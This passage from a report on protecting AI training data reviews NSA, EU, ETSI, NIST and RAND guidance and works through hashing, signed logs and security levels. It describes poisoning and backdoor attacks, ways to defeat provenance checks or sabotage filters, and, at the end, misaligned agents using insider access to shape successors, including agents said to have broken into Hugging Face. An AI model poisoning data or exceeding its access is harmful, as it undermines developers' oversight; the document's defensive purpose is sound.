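NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, namely US defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages the same groups to adopt the recommendations. Many of these organisations use models that somebody else trained, so they often have to rely on what the supplier tells them about the training data.

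The first of the three risks the agencies describe is the data supply chain. Data from outside may be bad when it arrives, and somebody may corrupt it afterwards. The second risk is maliciously modified data. This includes poisoning, but the agencies also discuss accidental problems under the same heading, such as missing descriptions, statistical bias and duplicates.

The third is data drift, in which the data a model receives in use starts to differ from its training data. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a malware detector may encounter a new kind of malware, or a merger may change which files employees open, causing a security system to flag normal work as an intrusion.

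NSA's rule for telling drift from an attack is unreliable. Under this rule, slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift, and abrupt ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. But one of NSA's own examples of drift is a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres. A distance of 60 miles would then arrive as about 97, and every reading would jump by 61 per cent at once without any attack. A backdoor, meanwhile, may cause no visible change. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the clean ones.

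NSA recommends regularly updating models with current data, the usual remedy for drift, but each update gives an attacker another opportunity to poison them.

### The ten practices

The table groups NSA's ten practices by the property they mainly protect.

| Mainly protects | Practice | Specific recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Use reliable sources and track provenance | Keep a signed record of changes that people can add to but not rewrite |
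| Integrity | Verify data in storage and transit | Compare checksums and cryptographic hashes |
| Integrity | Sign trusted versions | Sign the original; whoever makes a revision signs it, using a quantum-resistant method |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Use trusted infrastructure | Adopt a "zero trust" design and process data in secure enclaves |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Classify data and control access | Set protection by sensitivity; generally classify output at the same level as input |
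| Confidentiality | Encrypt data | Use AES-256; in transit, use TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption |
| Confidentiality | Store data securely | Use certified devices that comply with FIPS 140-3 |
| Confidentiality | Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise, or train without pooling the data |
| Confidentiality | Delete data securely | Erase the encryption key, erase the storage blocks, or overwrite the data before reusing or retiring a drive |
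| All three properties | Assess risks repeatedly | Use NIST's risk management frameworks |

Several of these recommendations are precise enough to put in a contract. AES-256 is a widely used encryption method, and TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. NSA recommends encrypting data during processing as well as in storage and transit. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures because a future quantum computer might be able to forge today's common signatures, and a company may need to verify a dataset many years after signing it.

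FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption. NSA notes that Level 3 of the previous version gives robust protection, but it leaves each organisation to choose a level based on its risks. Certification shows that a device encrypts properly, but it doesn't show whether the data on the device is genuine.

A zero-trust design checks every access request, even from inside the organisation's network. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where other programs cannot interfere with the work. Both could limit an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, who moved from one worker to several internal clusters.

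The advice on access control is less useful against tampering. Classifying data only by secrecy would give Olmo 3's public training data the lowest protection, although changing that data could change every model trained on it. An organisation also has to decide who may write to a dataset separately from who may read it. NSA mentions access controls but doesn't explain that distinction.

*NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that none of the ten practices in the NSA's guidance is specific to AI. This makes them easier to adopt, since many organisations already use some of them. But none covers backups, which an organisation needs to restore a dataset after discovering tampering.

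### A signed list and a log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Suppose a company plans to fine-tune an assistant on three files, containing product manuals, customer reviews and support tickets. Ana collects the files and computes their hashes, which are 7a1c, 41f0 and b83e. (Real hashes are much longer.) She lists the file names and hashes, then signs the list. The list is also a file, and its hash is c902.

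Ben then removes duplicates, which changes some files and therefore their hashes, so he makes and signs a new list. Carla does the same after removing personal details. Each also adds a signed entry to a log.

| Entry | Step | Hash of input list | Hash of output list | Hash of previous entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect the files | None | c902 | None | Ana |
| 2 | Remove duplicates | c902 | d417 | 90be | Ben |
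| 3 | Remove personal details | d417 | 5e2b | 3fa6 | Carla |

In practice, each entry should also identify the exact program and settings, so that somebody else can repeat the step and compare the result.

Including the hash of the previous entry makes the log hard to rewrite. If someone edits entry 1, its hash will no longer match the 90be recorded in entry 2. They would then have to change entry 2, which would no longer match the hash in entry 3, and they would need Ben's and Carla's keys to sign the new versions. They could still delete the latest entry and leave a shorter log that looks consistent. To prevent this, the company can send the hash of each new entry to someone outside the system. NSA calls for a signed, append-only log that no single party can secretly alter, but does not explain how to build one. Linking entries by their hashes is a common method.

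Before training, the company compares the files with the list, verifies the signatures on the list and the log, and confirms that the list is the one in the latest log entry. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before every training run, and stopping to audit the whole database if the check fails. The table shows what would happen in four attacks.

| Attack | Do the files match the list? | Are the signatures valid? | Is the list the latest in the log? |
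|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a stored file | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Someone swaps in an older signed dataset | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Someone changes a file and signs a new list and log entry with a stolen key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone poisons a review before Ana collects it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An intruder edits the support tickets after Carla has finished. The file's hash no longer matches the one on her list, so the company stops the training run and restores the file from a backup. The check would miss an edit made before Carla computed the hashes, but repeating her step on another machine would reveal it.

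If the intruder replaces all three files and signs a new list with their own key, the signature check fails because the company doesn't recognise the key. A cleverer intruder would put back the files and list that Ana originally signed. Her signature is real and every file matches, but the dataset again contains the personal details that Carla removed, or the known poison if she had removed that instead. The company can tell that this is the wrong version only by checking the log.

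A thief who steals Carla's signing key can change a file, make a new list and add a fourth log entry that describes the change as a formatting correction. Every check will still pass, but the thief can't hide the entry or place it earlier in the log, so Carla may notice a change she did not make. Once the company discovers the theft, it can return to the last version from before the key was stolen, if it kept a copy. It could have required a second person to repeat and sign each step, so that one stolen key would not be enough.

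An attacker posts a poisoned customer review, and Ana later downloads it with the others. The poisoned text is already in the file when she computes the first hash. Ben keeps the review because it is not a duplicate, and Carla keeps it because it contains no personal details. Every check passes because nobody changed the data without permission after it arrived. If someone reports the review later, the company can still use the log to work out which versions of the dataset contained it and which models it trained on them.

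Only a check of the content could have caught the review, and NSA recommends making one before signing a dataset on arrival.

### How specific the advice on poisoning is

The NSA gives its most specific advice on the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. It tells curators of image lists to publish a hash for every file, and users to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. It also recommends that curators regularly download the data again and check that any changed data is clean.

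These instructions are clear, but the comparison of old and new CC-3M files showed that a user who followed them could lose most of the images still online. The curator would have to inspect all the lost images to find the few, if any, that an attacker had replaced. NSA does not discuss these drawbacks. It also repeats the estimate that attackers could poison 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, without the researchers' caveat that nobody is likely to reach that figure.

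For web pages collected by a crawler, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might keep an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls a single page, but a network such as Pravda can publish the same claim on many sites. The filter would also discard much useful text that appears in only one place. NSA separately recommends removing duplicates, so a developer would have to count the copies first.

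If an organisation lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly, NSA advises against using it until some system for establishing trust exists. This would rule out the main source of pretraining text for most small developers. They could still use a model that someone else had trained on such text, but NSA warns that this carries the same danger and recommends asking the model's developer for assurances.

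**Provider certification.** NSA wants the makers of datasets and models to certify that their training data contains no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a provider could truthfully make it without looking for poisoned data, or after looking carefully and missing it, as the judges in the Phantom Transfer experiment did. NSA does not name an independent body to check the certificates or say what should happen if one is false.

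NSA also asks curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material, which nobody could honestly promise about two billion web images. Later in the guidance, NSA more usefully suggests that providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply test results. A buyer could then ask what kinds of poison the provider planted in its tests, how much the filter caught, and how much clean data it removed.

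NSA recommends using anomaly detection algorithms to find and remove statistically unusual data before training. It does not specify an algorithm, a threshold or an acceptable error rate. These algorithms would probably catch strings of random tokens but miss poison written as ordinary prose.

NSA recommends cleaning the data before every training run by filtering, sampling and normalising it. Filtering has the problems already described. Random sampling discards good data at the same rate as poisoned data, so a developer who wants to reduce 1,000 poisoned documents to about 100 has to discard 90 per cent of the dataset. Normalisation puts data into a consistent form, which may destroy a trigger made of strange characters but will leave a false statement intact.

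**More clean data.** NSA also suggests adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The 250-document experiment, which Souly and colleagues published five months later, undercuts this advice for backdoors. NSA gives the advice in a passage about false information, where dilution may work better, but one of its proposed methods, making slight variations of existing examples, would not add any missing facts.

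NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Its advice is therefore most specific about protecting data the organisation already holds. When the organisation has to judge whether the content is safe, the advice often gives only an aim.

The guidance has no separate advice for retrieval stores or agent memory. Its recommendations on signatures and provenance could apply to both, but an organisation would still have to decide who may add entries and what an agent may do based on an untrusted entry.

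### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law, unlike the NSA guidance. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, termed data poisoning in the article, and attacks on pretrained components.

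The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many of these systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 15(5) requires protection that suits the circumstances and risks, but it doesn't specify hashes, signatures, a log or any particular kind of storage. A company therefore has some freedom to choose its methods but has to justify them. The company in the worked example could use its log as evidence that it can detect tampering. It would need something else, such as content filters and tests of the finished model, to show that it had dealt with documents poisoned before collection.

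Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act may not cover a poisoned document in a retrieval store under its wording on data poisoning, because the document is not training data. But the article also requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and the document could count as such an input. General-purpose models fall under separate rules. If a company built a high-risk recruitment tool on Olmo 3, Article 15(5) would apply to the tool rather than to the base model alone.

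### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more detailed about what to record. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies have to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it.

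The standard is also not tied to the AI Act. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no associated directive or regulation. A company could use the standard to organise its security work, but shouldn't assume that following it will satisfy Article 15(5).

ETSI distinguishes between what an organisation "shall" do, which is necessary to meet the standard, and what it "should" do, which is a recommendation. For stored data, the requirements include:

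- keeping an inventory of assets, and controlling and authenticating their versions
- protecting training and test data from unauthorised access
- checking and cleaning data, and doing so again when user feedback changes the model
- giving development work a separate environment with no more access than it needs, and keeping non-public training data there
- keeping an audit trail for datasets, models and prompts
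- securely deleting data when the organisation retires a system

ETSI also requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. It doesn't require developers to publish hashes of datasets or to sign them, and it doesn't require an audit trail that nobody can rewrite. A company could therefore meet the standard with a log that a dishonest administrator could edit. The signed log in the worked example does more than the standard requires.

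The ETSI standard is more realistic about poisoned public data than the NSA guidance is. It states that developers will probably discover the poisoning only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

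Suppose a developer learns that an attacker bought a certain domain on 1 March. If the developer recorded each page's address and collection time, it can list everything it has collected from that domain since then. Without the times, it might have to discard years of good pages from the previous owner. If the attacker instead posted a comment on someone else's page, the address and time are less useful, because the developer also needs the collected text to check whether it includes the comment.

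Keeping that text can conflict with secure deletion. NSA acknowledges that its own advice has the same conflict, because an organisation may need to remove old material from a database meant to be append-only. One compromise is to delete a document but keep its hash, source and time of collection in the log. If somebody later finds a copy of a poisoned document, the developer can compute its hash and check whether the dataset contained it. This won't work if the copy differs from the deleted document by even one character.

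ETSI requires developers and operators to create and test a recovery plan, and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Organisations that use an outside provider must investigate its security and should make sure that it follows the standard. No law makes the standard binding on suppliers, but a large customer could do so by writing it into its contracts.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

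NIST has two unfinished projects on AI security, both voluntary. It recently renamed them, replacing "AI" with "SI" ("super intelligence"), to comply with a US executive order of 29 September 2026. The older documents keep their original names.

The first project applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published for comment. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May. The project's current page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as reviewing comments.

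Megas and colleagues give the protection of stored data the highest proposed priority for organisations securing AI systems. They say standard cybersecurity practices, such as encryption and backups, apply. These practices protect files from an intruder, but they do not remove poisoned content from a document that already contained it on arrival.

They do fill one gap in the ten NSA practices by recommending protected, regularly tested backups of clean training datasets, validated model versions and configuration files. An organisation can't always know whether a backup is clean, so keeping several versions from different dates is safer.

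The second project adapts NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. An "overlay" selects controls from the catalogue and explains how to apply them to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first AI overlay in January. It covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail, and is written for organisations that already use the catalogue's set of controls for systems of moderate importance.

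The outline proposes controls on stored information, integrity checks, automatic responses when a check fails, and provenance, but so far NIST has only listed these by name. It has written more about least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. It suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets and models. The credential that the intruder stole at Hugging Face lacked such limits.

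NIST planned to publish the first drafts of the overlays for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October, lists the 2025 concept paper and the January outline but no public draft. The overlay for AI developers, which would matter most for pretraining and post-training data, is planned to follow those for predictive and generative AI. Organisations will be free to adopt "as many – or as few" of the finished overlays' suggestions as apply to them, in NIST's words.

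## Security levels for stored data and each stage of the lifecycle

Government guidance lists controls but rarely specifies how strong an attacker they should stop. With RAND's security levels, an organisation first decides which attackers it needs to keep out, and the matching level describes the protection this takes. RAND wrote the levels to prevent model theft, so they need some adapting before organisations can use them to protect training data from tampering.

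### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each one corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
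| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack at the top of this scale to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They would spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

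To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then helped rate each attack's feasibility for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a system needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

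The ratings describe a single operation. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64 per cent of the time.

RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and deliberately left training data poisoning off its list of attacks. None of the defences in its security levels were chosen to stop poisoning, so a developer that reaches SL4 for its weights can't conclude that its datasets are equally safe from tampering.

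Many defences against theft would also help against tampering, because an intruder who can't get in can neither steal nor alter anything. Others would not help. RAND notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or block someone copying them. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this when they propose hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Such a limit would not stop poisoned data, which is small and only has to get in. At four bytes per token, the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues counted in their 250 documents come to about 1.7 megabytes, roughly 600,000 times less than a terabyte.

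### Extensions to insights, SL5 and inference centres

RAND has since applied its scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to acquire these insights and defines five levels of protection. Insights are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in documents, messages and researchers' heads. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The third level adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and checks on suppliers. The top two levels add shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel.

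Filtering code and data-mixing recipes are arguably insights too, so these levels could help keep them secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also accept that an organisation may choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. The same reasoning supports giving each kind of stored data its own level.

The preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, goes beyond theft to cover integrity as well as confidentiality. The assets it covers include inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies.

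Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poison and other hostile content, and only data that passes may move inside. The screening applies to anything a model might read, including test data, images and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for riskier data such as training sets. Anything the software flags or can't process goes into quarantine for human review. If there is too much to review, people may check a sample. The developer also records which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so it can rescan old data when the detector improves.

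People in this arrangement see only what the software flags, which may be very little, as in the Phantom Transfer experiment. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detecting hostile content is an open research problem. They describe the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and require developers to invest in better ones.

Most of the draft's other measures protect what is already inside the network. The internal network has no connection to outside networks, and programs must be tested and have a valid signature before they can run with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Two people must approve critical operations. The draft emphasises operations on weights and encryption keys, so a developer that wants the same rule for training data has to add it. The draft covers only SL5, and only measures that take years to prepare.

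RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links called data diodes, and relies on mathematical proof to check the most important components. It protects the secrecy and integrity of the model and the data it processes, but it does not remove a backdoor that was in the model when it arrived. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, since limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for many other uses. It considers existing technology good enough to build them and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

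### The missing scale for integrity

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity needs its own version of RAND's work, one that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. They recommend that NIST create voluntary frameworks for this.

The newer documents fill only part of the gap, since none provides a scale for protecting training data against attackers ranging from amateurs to states. The SL5 draft addresses poisoning but has no lower levels that a hospital or small developer could use. NIST's unfinished profile extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data, as the National Law Review notes, but neither the profile nor NIST's planned overlays rank protections by the attacker they should withstand. RAND's two reports from 2026 cover insights and finished models.

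Such a scale might also need different steps from RAND's. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of leading AI systems, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. Terrorist groups' limited skills would lead them towards crude poisoning of public datasets, which requires no break-in. Banerjee and Aarne do not consider criminals a main threat, because stealing weights or extorting a company pays better than tampering. RAND puts criminals and insiders together at SL3, but a developer worried about tampering would need that level mostly to guard against insiders.

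### Measures for stored training data

In the meantime, Banerjee and Aarne recommend several measures for stored training data. They did not test these measures, and most work only in combination with others.

**Write-once storage** lets a program save a file but not change it afterwards, so a corrected dataset has to be saved as a new file beside the old one. An intruder can't edit the finished corpus, but could change the training recipe so that the training program reads a different file. The list of approved files therefore needs the same protection as the files themselves.

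**Approval by several people** makes it harder for one insider to change a dataset. Suppose 50 employees can make changes, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of working for an attacker. There is about a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one of them does. If every change needs two people, the attacker needs two accomplices among the 50, and the chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. These numbers are invented and assume that an honest second person would notice a bad change. A reviewer who approves 10,000 examples without opening the file offers little protection, and even a careful one might miss poisoned examples that look like ordinary text.

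**Repeated hashing** reveals changes to files that should have stayed the same. It takes little compute, since one machine that hashes a gigabyte a second could check the 23.7 terabytes of text for the smaller Olmo 3 model in about 6.6 hours. The timing of the checks matters more. If the developer hashes the corpus once a week during a six-week training run, an intruder could alter a file, let the model train on it, and restore the original before the next check. Checking each file as the training program loads it would catch the altered file.

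**Separate copies** in different places let a developer recover from accidents and attacks. They help against an intruder only if each copy has its own administrator accounts, since otherwise one stolen account could alter them all. The copies also must not sync automatically, or an altered file will replace the good ones.

**Logged transformations** are a record of every filter and conversion, like the signed dataset log that protects an approved version. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data. They would like suppliers to prove who has handled the data they sell, but say methods for this need more research.

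The filtering code also needs protection, because an attacker could replace a filter with a worse one or poison the examples that the developer uses to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no single team knows every filter, requiring several people to approve updates, and planting known bad documents to test whether the filter still works. If a sabotaged filter misses 10 per cent of such documents, a test with 50 of them has a 99.5 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If it misses only 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 documents for a 95 per cent chance.

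An attacker could get around this test by adding an exception to the filter for their own documents, because the filter would still catch every document planted for the test. Comparing the filter's hash with that of the approved version would reveal the change, unless the attacker had made it before the approval.

A saved model can be hashed between training steps, but its weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the model and the details of its training after every adjustment, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes. Copies from 10,000 adjustments would take 260 terabytes, not counting the training details.

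### A level for each kind of stored data

No published framework assigns levels to all these stores. Every level in the next table is inferred from RAND's classes of attacker and from what the attacks in earlier sections achieved.

The security levels here are inferred from the strongest attacker likely to try altering the store. The level drops by one if the organisation would soon notice the change and could undo its effects without retraining a model. For a frontier developer, whose models may write code for banks and governments, the starting point is SL4 for anything that shapes or tests the model. It is SL3 for ordinary retrieval stores and for raw web text, which a state can poison more easily by publishing content online than by breaking into the store. For a hospital that adapts an existing model, the starting point is SL3 throughout, mainly because of insiders.

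| Stored data | Who could alter it | What a change could do | Noticing and undoing it | Frontier developer (inferred) | Hospital (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | Data engineers; collection programs | Add text that must still pass the filters | Compare with the original archive before training | SL2 | Holds none |
| Filtered corpus | Data engineers; processing programs | Add poison after filtering | Hashes can reveal it; repair after training takes weeks | SL4 | Holds none |
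| Post-training data | Staff, contractors and suppliers | Change what the model answers or refuses | Hard to see by reading; requires retraining | SL4 | SL3 |
| Filter code and recipes | Engineers; maintainers of outside software | Let poison into every later dataset | Hashes can reveal it; poison may already be in use | SL4 | SL3 |
| Test sets | Evaluation staff; authors of public tests | Hide damage to a model | Repeat the tests with a clean copy | SL3 | SL2 |
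| Saved models | Engineers; training programs | Replace the model itself | Hashes can reveal it; later versions may build on the substitute | SL4 | SL3 |
| Retrieval store | Employees; sometimes outsiders | Change answers immediately | Delete the document; actions already taken remain | SL2, or SL3 if agents act on it | SL3 |
| Audit logs | Administrators | Hide any of the other changes | Requires a separate copy | SL4 | SL3 |

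Some of these levels could reasonably be one higher or lower, and their order is easier to defend than the exact numbers. Logs, for example, don't affect a model directly, but they need at least as much protection as the most important data store they cover. Otherwise, an intruder who can change the post-training data might also be able to change its log, which would make the log useless as evidence.

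The frontier developer's levels could also rise. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a developer whose models are close to fully automating AI research, because states would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its work. SL5 would make sense for that developer's saved models, post-training data and filter code, and the logs of changes to them.

A data store's security level can't be higher than that of the accounts and programs allowed to write to it. Restricting access to a corpus therefore helps very little if a poorly protected program can still rewrite it. At Hugging Face, the intruder entered through a program that converted datasets.

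A developer may be able to protect a finished corpus against tampering at SL4 without keeping every disk in an SL4 building. Keeping a corpus secret requires guarding every copy, but to detect changes the developer can concentrate on guarding the list of hashes, the keys that sign the list, and the machines that check and load the data. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of 100,000 files fill only 3.2 megabytes. An intruder could still alter files on the ordinary disks, but the developer would catch the change before training and restore the files from a backup, so the attack would delay training instead of poisoning the model. This works only once the corpus is finished, because before then there is no approved list to compare it with.

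### A hospital that adapts an existing model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its own discharge letters, and connects it to a retrieval store of treatment guidelines. Doctors use the model to look up doses and draft letters. An employee with a grievance, or someone who has stolen an employee's password, is a more realistic threat than a top-priority attack by a state, which is unlikely.

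The guidelines deserve the most attention. If somebody changes a dose there, a doctor could receive the wrong figure minutes later, and deleting the document wouldn't undo a prescription. The hospital could require two clinicians to approve each change and could give the assistant read-only access. The hospital should also keep earlier versions so it can quickly restore the correct text.

The 5,000 letters change less often. The hospital can freeze a version before fine-tuning, record its hashes, and have another department store them. That department could also keep a set of questions about doses and prevent the people adapting the model from editing them. When the hospital downloads the model, it can compare the files with hashes that the supplier published elsewhere. It can then keep that version until it has tested a newer one.

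Bringing a whole hospital up to SL3 would be a large project. The approved guidelines, test questions and hashes could instead go on a small separate system with its own accounts. Patient letters need strong protection for privacy anyway, though keeping them secret doesn't by itself stop authorised staff from altering them.

None of these steps would remove poison that was in the model before the hospital downloaded it, and the experiment by Alber and colleagues suggests that standard benchmarks may not reveal it. The hospital has to ask its supplier how it protected and filtered the training data. It should also test the model on the drugs and conditions its doctors deal with, and have a doctor check any answer that affects treatment.

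### Why better storage does not stop published poison

A security level measures how hard it is to break into a developer's systems. Even an amateur can try to poison the training data of a developer at SL5 by posting a comment on a public page and waiting for a crawler to collect it, because this doesn't require breaking in.

The total number of poisoned documents in a corpus is

T = Ns + A

where N is the number of poisoned pages or comments that an attacker tries to publish, s is the share that ends up in the filtered corpus, and A is the number that intruders add to the stored data. Better storage reduces A. It has no effect on N or s.

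Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned comments into a developer's corpus, which would take about 190,000 attempts at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. An intruder then adds another 1,000 poisoned documents through the developer's weak security. Storing the corpus at SL5 might keep out all of the intruder's documents, but the 250 comments would remain, and they are enough for the gibberish backdoor.

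The SL5 draft tries to reduce s by screening data in the staging area, but it says no adequate method exists for this screening.

### The levels developers have reached

Public evidence about developers' actual security is thin, and most of it predates 2026. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. In a talk titled *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Her estimate was informal, since developers don't publish their levels. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, which gives her close contact with these companies but also a reason to stress how far they have to go.

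The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and note that current AI chips lack some of the security features it needs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, and AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers may already have the measures in the lower security levels for protecting insights.

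Developers' published commitments don't give a clearer answer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The criteria cover risk management in general, so these scores can't be converted into RAND levels. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" often make commitments hard to check, and they caution that a written policy may not reflect what a company does.

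Belfield and Thiergart's estimates use a scale designed for protection against weight theft. A developer could therefore be rated SL3 even if it keeps its preference data on a system that dozens of contractors can edit.

### Cost, slower research and insiders

The main objection to higher levels is that they slow research down. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would reduce developers' productivity so much that the industry has been reluctant to adopt them. The problem is worse for data than for finished models because researchers change data so often. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. If a team changed its data 20 times in that period and waited two hours for each approval, it would lose 40 hours.

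A developer could avoid most of that delay by letting researchers experiment freely on copies and requiring approval only for the data that goes into the final model. The SL5 draft makes a similar compromise for code, allowing unreviewed experiments to run in confined environments but requiring programs with direct access to the most sensitive weights to be tested and signed. The danger is that someone will release an experimental model as a product without repeating its training on approved data.

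The drawbacks of compartmentalisation are harder to reduce. In her talk, Thiergart argued that the strict form used in government would lower AI developers' productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up the work on filters, while protecting against insiders, could make the filters worse and so let in more published poison. Dividing the work would also give a lot of power to the few people who still understood the whole system.

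Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two security levels for insights to add little burden, but they expect the fourth and fifth to change how an organisation works and possibly require government help. For training data, it makes sense to start with hashes, narrow write permissions and a second approver for final datasets, since a developer can add these without new buildings or chips.

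Insiders are a problem at every level because some people need permission to change the data. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip designs. That was theft, but someone with permission to edit a dataset could poison it. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of background checks and monitoring for staff, but doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the attackers SL5 is meant to withstand.

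Senior staff are especially hard to restrain. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Requiring two approvals won't help much if the second approver works for the first. The second approver should report to someone else. NIST's control catalogue also suggests rotating the people who approve changes to make collusion harder.

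An AI agent that writes or filters training data for the next model also has an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals its developer did not intend could use this access to pass them on to its successor, although they thought current models probably weren't capable of this. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so it would be unwise to rely on that judgement. The SL5 draft treats misaligned models as a kind of insider but has no measures specific to them yet. A developer can at least deny its agents permission to change approved datasets, test sets or logs, and require a person to approve any data they propose.
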